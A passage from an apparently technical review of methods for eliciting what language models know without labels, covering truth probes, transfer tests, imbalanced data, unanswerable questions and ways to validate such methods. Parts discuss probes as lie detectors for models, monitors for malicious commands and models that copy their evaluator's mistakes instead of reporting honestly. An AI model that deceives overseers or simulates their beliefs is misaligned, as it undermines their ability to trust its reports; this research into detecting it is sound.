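They also trained probes only to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using text that contained no true or false statements. These probes were accurate on Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. Someone who tested only on the translations would have wrongly concluded that the probes detected truth.

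Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In the two larger models, all the probing techniques exceeded 95% accuracy on the Spanish translations after training only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. Most of the techniques were supervised, but CCS, which is unsupervised, also passed 95%. This is a demanding test of transfer because the number comparisons and Spanish translations have little in common apart from being true or false.

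A probe direction's effect on the model's answers can also carry over to a new subject. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city statements and their negations, then added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far this moved LLaMA-2-13B's answer towards the one it gives to true statements. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one moved it 85% of the way, and the direction from CCS only 31%, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So a probe can classify statements on a new subject well without having found the direction that most affects the model's answers. But a large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text moved the answer 70% of the way.

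Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the subject, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The other direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

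A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart, so it will usually learn a mixture. The table shows its scores with two possible mixtures, treating the directions as perpendicular and of equal length:

| Statement | General part | Polarity part | Score with equal weights | Score with polarity counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
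| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Both mixtures are perfect on affirmative statements. On negated ones, the first can't separate true from false, and the second gets everything backwards.

The same formula shows when CCS should avoid the problem. If a statement has truth value $\tau$, its negation has $-\tau$, so after subtracting the means the two halves of the pair are

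$$\tau\, t_G + \tau\, t_P \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\tau\, t_G + \tau\, t_P$$

The general part changes sign between a statement and its negation but the polarity part doesn't, so a probe has to ignore the polarity part to give opposite verdicts. Consistency is therefore useful as long as the pairs consist of statements and their negations. Pairs such as "The review is positive" and "The review is negative" contain no negated statement, so any mixture of the two directions would be consistent on them.

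Bürger and colleagues tested CCS with pairs of this kind, holding out one subject at a time. CCS averaged 84.8% accuracy on the unseen subject, compared with 94.6% for supervised logistic regression. Its accuracy varied by 6.4 points between training runs, and logistic regression's by 0.7. CCS's average is much better than the near-chance result Levinstein and Herrmann got with similar pairs, so their failure isn't inherent to CCS. The two experiments differ in model, layer and type of probe, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

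Supervised probes trained on affirmative and negated English statements also carried over to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to German translations. Adding these statement types didn't reveal a third important direction. The two directions account for over 60% of the variation related to truth but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. An unsupervised method therefore has to remove much of the other variation before truth can stand out.

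### Does a model have one truth direction?

Later work, nearly all of it with supervised probes, suggests that whether a probe carries over depends on the layer, the task and the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on them from layer 4. On their negations, it scored false statements above true ones almost every time between layers 4 and 10 (an AUROC near 0), then worked well in the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B, the general and polarity directions were about equally important. The two-direction picture may therefore describe only one stage of the model's processing. This can't explain all the failures on negated statements, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of their model.

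*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not all models have a consistent truth direction. More capable models had stronger representations of truth, particularly under negation. Probes trained on simple statements carried over to logical combinations and to question answering, although *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes the transfer to broad question sets as weaker.

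That paper attributes the failure to the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes trained on single facts worked on two facts joined by "and", but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about the longer lists, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for detecting it.

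Probes trained only on common misconceptions seem to transfer poorly to other subjects. In *The Confidence Manifold*, supervised probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a dataset of such misconceptions, averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Probes trained on each of those datasets reached between 0.61 and 0.96. Adding more than one dataset to the training data helped all five instruction-tuned models. Mistral 7B, for example, gained 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions. The older GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points.

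*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes carried over well among five types of truth but failed to detect lies told to please the user or lies in settings where the expected answer was inverted. Probes trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so directions that work across domains exist, but training on fewer domains didn't produce them.

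Unsupervised methods can also train on many subjects at once, which is easy because nobody has to label the data. Mixing subjects should make it harder for a probe to rely on a quirk of one of them. The probe could still rely on a feature that all the subjects share, and an unsupervised method has no labels to rule that feature out.

### A probe for popular opinion

A probe can transfer between datasets because they share a feature other than truth. For example, a sentiment probe will transfer from film reviews to product reviews. Datasets can also share a format. In *Rift*, a supervised probe for lies in a small Qwen model had a perfect AUROC when transferred between geography, science and history, with 12 facts per subject. But lies may also have differed from honest responses in some other way that was common to all three subjects, and the experiment didn't test transfer to a different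 format.

The hardest case is a shared human belief. Imagine a probe that tracks what most people would say, and suppose that most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia:

| Subject | Statement | Is it true? | Would most people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (training) | Cows are mammals | Yes | Yes |
| Animals (training) | Frogs are mammals | No | No |
| Cities (transfer test) | Cairo is in Egypt | Yes | Yes |
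| Cities (transfer test) | Lima is in Norway | No | No |
| A misconception | Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes |
| A misconception | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | No |

The probe gets every statement about animals right and transfers perfectly to cities, but it gets both statements about the misconception wrong. Testing transfer from cities to animals wouldn't reveal the problem either. If a third subject had 100 statements, five of them about misconceptions, the probe would score 95%, and the five errors would look random.

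Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't separate truth from common belief. They chose simple, uncontroversial statements so that a probe's errors wouldn't just reflect the model's ignorance. This sensible choice also means that truth and common belief agree on almost every statement in the data.

### Which changes make a transfer test informative?

The most informative changes between training and test are those that reverse a rival feature:

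| Change between training and test | Feature that should fail | Feature that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New subject, same kind of sentence | A quirk of one subject | Word association |
| Adding "not" | Word association | Popular opinion |
| Joining statements with "and" and with "or" | A sum of word associations | Popular opinion |
| "Larger than" becomes "smaller than" | "The first number is larger" | Popular opinion |
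| Ordinary facts become misconceptions | Popular opinion | What an informed person would say |

Tests on negated statements and on "smaller than" statements are informative only if researchers keep the sign from the training data, since a rival feature's verdicts may all reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B version they separate in the same direction.

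A probe can also rank compound statements perfectly without tracking whether they are true. For example, it could add 1 for each city that appears with its own country and subtract 1 for each city that appears with a different one. Two true statements would score 2, one true and one false would score 0, and two false would score −2. This ranks true compounds above false ones both for "and" and for "or", so the AUROC is 1 on each dataset. But a mixed pair scores 0 in both, even though it is false with "and" and true with "or". Testing the two kinds of compound together, with one threshold, would reveal the problem, because the probe would misclassify the mixed pairs of one kind.

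A test can also put a premise before the statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) uses affirmed and negated premises, and argues that a probe has failed to reveal a belief if its outputs are inconsistent with each other. This test can catch a probe whose output doesn't depend on the context, but a probe that tracks what a sensible reader would conclude should still pass.

None of these logical changes rules out the possibility that a method is finding popular opinion rather than truth. That requires subjects where truth and common belief differ, such as the answers of characters with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from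 incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

Questions about common misconceptions test more directly whether the method has picked up popular opinion, but the model may share those misconceptions. As with reworded questions, the test needs a supervised probe as a control, here trained on some of the misconceptions and tested on the rest.

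## Does it cope with lopsided data and unanswerable questions?

Benchmarks for unsupervised elicitation usually have about as many true items as false ones, and a definite answer for every item. Real data may not be like this. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in each dataset and aimed CCS at questions with "a well-defined answer", leaving unclear answers and the calibration of the probe's probabilities to later work. But someone searching for malicious commands would mostly have harmless ones, and wouldn't know the proportion without labels. Some questions also have no right answer, or have one that the model doesn't know.

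Canavan and colleagues took away each comfort in turn. They knew of no earlier work on either problem in unsupervised elicitation.

### How mean subtraction can remove the truth

CCS and the PCA probe both subtract the means, which works only if the right answer varies. In the earlier toy example, if "Yes" is right for every training question, the truth part of +1 or −1 always occurs together with the word part, so subtracting the means removes it entirely.

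Less extreme sets lose part of the signal. If "Yes" is right for a share $q$ of the questions, the difference between the two halves after subtraction is $4(1-q)$ where "Yes" is right and $-4q$ where it is wrong, and its variance is $16q(1-q)$:

| Share where "Yes" is right | Difference where "Yes" is right | Difference where "Yes" is wrong | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
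| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

PCA picks the direction with the most variance. At 99%, a rival feature needs only a fifth of truth's usual spread to win.

This damage happens in training. On test questions, subtraction shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking, so a probe that got its direction from other data would still rank them equally well. Subtraction can still distort the verdicts, because the training scores average zero and zero is the dividing line. In a forum post on the paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that this makes it hard for a classifier to learn to answer "no" to most questions. Calibrated zero-shot answers have a similar flaw because they are split evenly between the two options, so at least 49% are wrong on a set in which 99% of the items are safe. The imbalance tests avoid the issue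 by using AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

### Training on only correct or only incorrect solutions

On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, using Llama 3.1 8B. CCS and the PCA probe did significantly worse than with a balanced set when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all were incorrect.

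The toy example predicts the first result but not the second. If "No" is right every time, subtraction should remove truth just as thoroughly. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps the model's judgments were mixed even though the labels were lopsided, since a model of this size may recognize blatant errors and miss subtle ones. Suppose the truth part of the "Yes" half is −1 for a blatant error and +0.2 for a missed one, in equal numbers. The mean is −0.4, and subtraction leaves −0.6 and +0.6, which still vary along the truth direction. The truth part may vary less for correct solutions. Researchers could check this by comparing how widely a supervised probe's scores vary within each group.

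ICM has a related weakness. Wen and colleagues use consistency rules to stop it from giving every item the same label, but in a set of only correct solutions, every item should be labelled "true". Correct solutions to a problem all give the same answer, so the GSM8K rule allows labelling them all "true" or all "false". The random labels that start the search might influence which labelling ICM settles on. Canavan and colleagues tested the bootstrapping method, which takes less compute, instead of ICM, so this is still a guess.

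### Safe and malicious commands

The other imbalance test uses sequences of ten computer commands. Some only carry out an administrator's task, while others also download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. A method has to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that is 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

At 99% and 100%, only the supervised probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. This probe never trains on the command sequences, so their balance can't affect it. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 on that model with balanced data. Training on easy labels was therefore the best option on the larger model, but it wasn't dependable.

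The unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would do little better than chance.

Methods could also score higher on this dataset by detecting which model wrote the commands. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A detector for that model's style would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79 without recognizing anything malicious. There is no evidence that any of the methods relied on style, but a score below 0.79 doesn't rule it out.

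Even 0.87 can mean far more false alarms than catches when malicious sequences are rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a user could catch 79% of the malicious sequences while wrongly flagging 21% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 sequences, 100 of them malicious, the user would catch 79 and wrongly flag about 2,100.

Canavan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, using zero-shot answers as rough labels and resampling the training data to make it more balanced. On the command sequences, the zero-shot answers score no better than 0.75, so the rough labels would contain many errors. Another option is to ask for comparisons. If the order is random, "Sequence A is more suspicious than sequence B" is true about half the time, whatever the share of malicious sequences. But if 99% of sequences are safe, about 98% of random pairs contain two safe ones, and the question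 has no clear answer for those pairs.

### Mixing maths with political opinions

Canavan and colleagues tested how methods handle questions that have no right answer by mixing GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

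They measured AUROC on the maths, together with the relative confidence of the maths scores. Write $G$ for the scores on maths, $P$ for those on political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. Relative confidence is the share of the total variance that comes from variation within the maths scores, when both sources count equally:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

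Here are three invented cases:

| Scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | $(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2$ | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths at +1 or −1, politics at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Maths and politics both at +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Maths all near +1, politics all near −1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 | 2% |

With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.8 on the maths, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a relative confidence below 60% means the political scores are spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores.

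The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, as in the last row of the table. This fits its loss, which rewards consistency and confidence, since a probe that calls every maths solution true and every political claim false is both consistent and confident. It also fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence loss pulls CCS towards directions of high variance, because the source of a text is probably one of the largest differences in such a mixture. Cluster normalization, which subtracts means within groups of similar texts, seems well suited to fixing this failure, but Canavan and colleagues tried it only on the maths problems with a professor's answer.

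Bootstrapping did well on the maths but labelled the political claims as if they were factual questions, and ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. The model may really represent those answers as correct, in which case the labels accurately reflect what it represents. But each round's labels become the next round's examples, so bootstrapping could also have amplified a slight leaning until every liberal answer was marked correct. Comparing the first round's scores with the last round's would help show which happened.

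The researchers concede that the mixture isn't very realistic and that the large difference between its two halves led some methods to sort examples by source. They also didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, or weak-to-strong methods, which train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. This gap matters because, on ordinary benchmarks, fine-tuning on self-generated labels worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

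### What should a method report when the model doesn't know?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a score of 0.5 for an unanswerable question is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate true statements from false ones. They propose a third verdict, "neither", for statements where what the model has learned supports neither the statement nor its negation. Their examples are statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

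In tests on 16 models, supervised probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements containing invented names as true or false, even with an added procedure that lets a probe abstain. Probes trained on all three kinds of statement did much better, so the activations distinguish the invented statements from the others, though this may partly reflect how unusual the names look.

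A CCS probe could signal doubt by assigning 0.5 to both halves of a contrast pair, or by assigning 0 to both, which would mean that neither half has support. The loss is higher in both cases than for a confident guess, so training favours making up an answer when a question has none.

A single score may also fail to detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) treats these as separate problems. In five models, the output's confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it barely distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A supervised probe for answerability could tell those two apart but barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

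On a standard benchmark, that probe had an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.87. Wagner's harder test used real questions from one online forum, some of which rest on a false assumption:

| Method | AUROC for detecting false assumptions |
|---|---|
| Trained on the output's confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Trained on the question's wording | 0.59 |
| Trained on activations | 0.69–0.73 |

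So the activations contain some information about faulty questions that doesn't show in the output's confidence. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a similar gap in the models it examines, which carry a signal that a question is unanswerable but on average still lean towards answering 27% of such questions. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to recover this kind of information, but the probes in Wagner's experiments needed labels.

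*Second Guess* (2026) proposes a way to detect a model's doubt without labels. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, with "I don't know" added as an option the second time, and any change of answer counts as "I don't know". This would miss confident errors, because the model would keep its answer both times, and a model that is sensitive to the order of the options might change an answer it knows.

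### Is calibrated doubt necessary?

A method is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and so on for other levels. A method can track what a model knows without being calibrated. For example, multiplying a linear probe's weights and constant by ten turns an output of 0.60 into 0.98, but doesn't change which answers the probe judges true or how it ranks them. A small set of labelled questions would be enough to correct the scale. If the model is certain of something false, a method that reports its belief accurately will also be overconfident.

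Rescaling can't fix the results on political claims, though, because those claims scored about as far from the middle as maths questions did. If a model has no information that settles a question, a confident verdict must come from something else, such as the source of the text. A method that tracks knowledge must therefore be less confident where the model has less information. This is a weaker requirement than exact calibration, which is a convenience for researchers who have some labels. Exact calibration matters more to users who have none, because they can't correct the scale and may act on the number as it stands.

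The weaker condition is also gameable. A method could pass the political test just by recognizing politics and giving a middling score. The supervised ceiling, which did well on this test, may work that way, since its training set the target for political claims at 0.5. A probe for what people believe might pass too, because people disagree about such claims. A better test would cross the subject with whether the question has an answer:

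| Item | What a good method reports | What a method that only recognizes the subject reports |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a proposed solution | High or low | High or low |
| Maths problem with a necessary figure missing | Middle | High or low |
| Factual claim about a politician | High or low | Middle |
| Opinion about policy | Middle | Middle |

The shortcut shows up in the middle two rows. Each kind of item also needs a baseline that uses only the wording. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trains supervised probes to detect unanswerable questions and compares them with such a baseline. The probes do far better than the baseline on the maths questions, but in the sets of "known unknowns", wording alone is enough to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

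## Can it be tested on questions people cannot label?

Unsupervised elicitation cannot be tested directly on questions people cannot label, because there is no answer key. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Without labels for such cases, an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically. The researchers say this could happen even to a method that passes their stress tests, since real tasks may be difficult in ways nobody has foreseen.

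Checking the method's verdicts by hand won't reveal errors that the checkers would also make. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are illegal, and lawyers reading the records would recognize 60 of those but not the other 40. A method that predicts what the lawyers would say flags exactly those 60. The lawyers agree with every flag and find nothing wrong with the unflagged actions, so the method appears to make no errors even though it missed 40% of the violations.

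Researchers therefore have to use questions that do have an answer key but resemble unlabellable ones in some way:

| Substitute | Where the answer key comes from | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld labels | Experimenters who hide it | Questions with hidden labels resemble questions with none |
| Hard questions after training on easy ones | People who can answer the hard ones | Going from easy to hard resembles going from hard to unanswerable |
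| Tasks that people do badly | Records | Lacking a skill resembles holding a false belief |
| A weak model in place of people | An ordinary benchmark | Weak models make the mistakes people make |
| Answers that arrive later or by machine | Events, experiments or proof checkers | The model has information about the answer beforehand |

### Hiding the labels

Most of the experiments described so far hide the labels from the method and use them for scoring. This measures what a user without labels would get, as long as the answers don't influence the experimenters' other choices. Canavan and colleagues have stricter rules than most. During training, their methods can't use the proportion of true items, the identity of the distracting features, or which items have an answer at all. But the researchers still used labels to choose the layer and the sign. To avoid this, one team could make every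 choice and submit its answers to a second team, which would hold the answer key and score them once.

The test is more informative about human error if the people who supply the human labels know much less than the people who wrote the answer key. This is feasible in specialized fields. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with a PhD, or studying for one, can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specific physics problems wrong. Researchers could use such people's labels as the human baseline, score against a better-checked key, and see whether an unsupervised method repeats their mistakes. This experiment couldn't detect mistakes that the writers of the key share, so a probe that detects what the best experts would say would also pass.

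### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization is both a way to test unsupervised elicitation and its main competitor. It competes because it also needs no labels for the hard questions, and its labels for the easy questions show the model what it is being asked.

Early results were strong. Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on school science, high-school and college science and maths, trivia that requires combining facts, and maths word problems. Training on easy questions usually closed 70–100% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy after training on hard questions. It worked less well when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, prompts with third-grade examples closed 57% of the gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples.

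Training on easy labels can even work better than training on hard ones when the hard labels are unreliable. The same researchers assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On the college questions, training on easy data did better once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. They suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by encouraging it to answer from a general representation of truth. But they could test this only where people had labelled the hard questions reliably, and they say the results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

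Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are less optimistic. They measured how hard each question is for language models, using the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Their measure comes from educational testing, and assumes that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

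$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability score equals the question's difficulty score, and an 88% chance when its ability score is 2 points higher. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models were less accurate than they had been without training.

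The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because "hard" means different things in them. Most of the measures in the earlier paper, such as school grade, describe what people find hard. Kordi and colleagues found that these measures are only weakly related to what models find hard. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty on a set of maths problems, and most were close to zero. For elicitation, human difficulty matters more because it determines which questions people can label. The ideal question is hard for people and easy for the model. The newer results mostly concern questions at the edge of the model's ability, where it may have little knowledge to elicit.

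The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the weights of models that already followed instructions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods of training Qwen models on simpler instances of a task, then tests the models on more complex ones, such as plans with more steps. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the complex instances, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. The weak results from Kordi and colleagues may therefore be due as much to plain fine-tuning as to easy labels.

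None of these three papers includes an unsupervised method. Canavan and colleagues did compare the two approaches, and neither consistently did better. It would help to plot the results of both at several levels of human difficulty instead of reporting one average. If the unsupervised method's lead grows steadily as people find the questions harder, that gives some reason to expect a lead on questions people can't answer at all, whereas a constant or shrinking lead does not.

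Researchers can also vary the quality of the evaluator instead of the difficulty of the question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good the current one is, and then asks it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Researchers could test this by leaving their best evaluators out of training and checking whether the model's answers for a "better" evaluator match those evaluators' judgments. They would still have to assume that the trend continues beyond the best evaluator available.

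### A task on which ICM beat people

Some tasks have reliably recorded answers even though people do badly at them. Wen and colleagues used blog posts whose writers had reported their gender. Each item pairs a post by a man with one by a woman, and the task is to say which one the man wrote. Five native English speakers with experience in reading and writing labelled 100 test pairs.

| Source of the answers | Original accuracy | Accuracy in a later re-test |
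|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | – |
| Zero-shot | about 65% | about 75% |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% | – |
| ICM | 79.7% | – |
| Correct labels | 80.5% | about 78% |

ICM's lead over people is too large to be chance. ICM scores 20 points higher, and with 100 pairs, the human score has a standard error of about 5 points. A method that tracked these annotators' judgment would score about 60%, so the result is good evidence that ICM was not tracking it.

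A re-test by Shrivastava and colleagues makes ICM's result much weaker evidence that the method found something missing from the model's direct answers. They got much better zero-shot answers, possibly because their prompt had a different format. In the original figures, ICM closes about 95% of a 15.5-point gap between direct answers and correct labels. In the re-test, that gap is only about 3 points, and simple bootstrapping closes it. A method that tracked the model's output would therefore do nearly as well as one that tracked its knowledge. They also failed to reproduce ICM's result with the published code. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%.

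Random labels in the prompt hurt the model's performance on this task but improved it on the other three benchmarks. So bootstrapping's success here probably depends on the content of its labels, not just on the model seeing examples.

The annotators were also close to guessing, getting only 53.8% right on another set of 48 pairs. People who have little idea of the answer don't share a confident mistake that a method could pick up. On a better task, people would agree with each other and feel sure, but usually be wrong according to the records.

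### Using a weak model in place of people

Collin Burns, who co-wrote the CCS paper, worked with a different group on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in 2023. Hase and colleagues describe its method as fine-tuning a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. Because an ordinary benchmark provides the correct answers, researchers can check whether the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes.

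Wen and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation a special case of this, in which researchers ignore the weak supervisor. The strong model trained on weak labels is then a baseline. Suppose the weak model is right on 70% of the questions, training on its labels gets the strong model to 80%, and an unsupervised method gets it to 85%. The unsupervised method has avoided some errors that the strong model would have learned from the weak model's labels. Whether it would also avoid human errors depends on how similar they are to the weak model's errors.

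They probably differ in where they occur. If human and model difficulty are almost unrelated, a weak model will often fail on questions that people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard. (Grade level and length of answer are only rough stand-ins for human error, though, so the errors themselves might overlap more.)

A more serious difference is that a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text containing human errors, so a feature for human belief may be prominent in its activations. It is much less likely to have a prominent feature for what one particular small model would say. A method could therefore easily avoid the weak model's mistakes and still reproduce human ones. The weak model's errors may also be more scattered, which would make them easier to avoid.

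Researchers could partly correct for the differences between the weak model's errors and human errors. Small models are trained on human text and repeat popular misconceptions, so researchers could restrict the test to questions on which the weak model and most people give the same wrong answer. They could also fine-tune the weak model on real human answers, including mistakes. These changes would bring the test closer to the situation it is meant to represent, but they would require data on human errors, which the weak model was supposed to replace.

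### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have answers next year, and forecasting questions are the most developed example. *Future-as-Label* (2026) builds training data for forecasting by freezing a collection of news at a chosen date, leaving out articles without a clear publication date, and writing yes-no questions about later events. These events all happen after the model's original training data ends, so the model can't have memorized the outcomes. The method trains the model on the outcomes, so it would be a natural supervised ceiling for an unsupervised method.

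As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have tried CCS, a PCA probe or ICM on resolved forecasts. In the closest work, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, generated related questions for each one, and looked for contradictions, such as a candidate being rated more likely to win by at least 5 points than by at least 1.

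The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). One comparison method replaces each set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set. It needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the questions, so it is unsupervised in the same sense as CCS's consistency loss. It reduced the error by 2.8%. Combining ten separate forecasts of the same event reduced it by 6.6%, and the main method, which trains on past outcomes, reduced it by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed all the contradictions but increased the error by 4.0%.

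The 2.8% is not evidence of hidden knowledge, because making forecasts consistent reduces the total error even if the forecaster knows nothing. Take forecasts of 0.7 that a candidate wins and 0.5 that she loses. The nearest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4:

| What happens | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| She wins | (0.3² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.17 | (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16 |
| She loses | (0.7² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.37 | (0.6² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.36 |

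The score improves by 0.01 either way. The same holds for any set of questions whose outcomes must be consistent with one another, as long as the score covers the whole set. Yuan and colleagues score only the original questions, where an improvement isn't guaranteed, but some of the gain may still come from arithmetic.

Prediction markets make forecasts particularly useful for separating knowledge from human belief, because the market price is a direct record of what people thought at the time. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $m$ for the price and $s$ for the unsupervised method's score. If the method only tracks what people believe, and the price captures that belief well, then

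$$Y \perp s \mid m$$

If the method's score improves predictions for someone who already knows the market price, the method has found information that the price didn't reflect. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may have no information beyond what the price reflects. Even perfect elicitation can't reveal how an event will turn out if the model's information doesn't settle it.

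Scientific experiments raise the same difficulty, and someone may also have leaked or predicted the result. Formal proofs partly avoid this difficulty, because a mathematical statement is already true or false before anyone proves it. A program checks each step of the proof, so the answer key doesn't depend on a person's opinion of the argument. But someone still has to check that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question. Most statements that people try to prove are also true, so the test would need false variants that can't be recognized from their wording. It is unclear whether anyone has tested an unsupervised method on either kind of question.

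### The objection from human belief

All these tests need an answer key that people accept, so a probe for what a human would say gives the same answers as a probe for truth on every question that humans can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training. It compares an honest system, which gives the answer it considers most probable, with a version of the human simulator.

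Friedl and colleagues show that a training strategy with no preference between systems that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, which are all correct in training but would be wrong on code with subtler faults. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible in training copies the evaluator.

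The theorem covers training that depends only on feedback about behaviour. CCS gets no feedback and reads activations, so the theorem doesn't show that CCS must fail. Friedl and colleagues suggest using a model's internals as a possible solution. But any evaluation of CCS has the same problem if the people who write the answer key are always right on the test questions.

People are sometimes wrong and later find out. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Just as the evidence for Neptune existed before anyone observed it, a model might contain enough evidence against a confident human consensus before people give up that consensus. On such questions, a probe for human belief would be wrong, while a probe for the model's knowledge could be right.

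However, the reversal has to come after the model's training text ends, so famous older ones won't work. Doctors once blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and later learned that a bacterium causes many of them. Every current model was trained on text about this, so an informed person's answer is now the correct one.

### A test with 400 claims

Such a test could use 400 claims on which most experts agreed at the model's training cutoff. Later evidence would have overturned the consensus on 200 of them and confirmed it on the other 200. Each overturned claim would be paired with a confirmed one from the same field, with a similar level of agreement and a similar minority of published dissenters. Half the claims in each group would state the consensus view and half its opposite, so answering "true" every time would be right half the time in either group. Researchers would keep only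 claims on which the model gives the consensus answer when asked directly. Before the test, they would use ordinary facts to determine which sign of the probe's output means "true".

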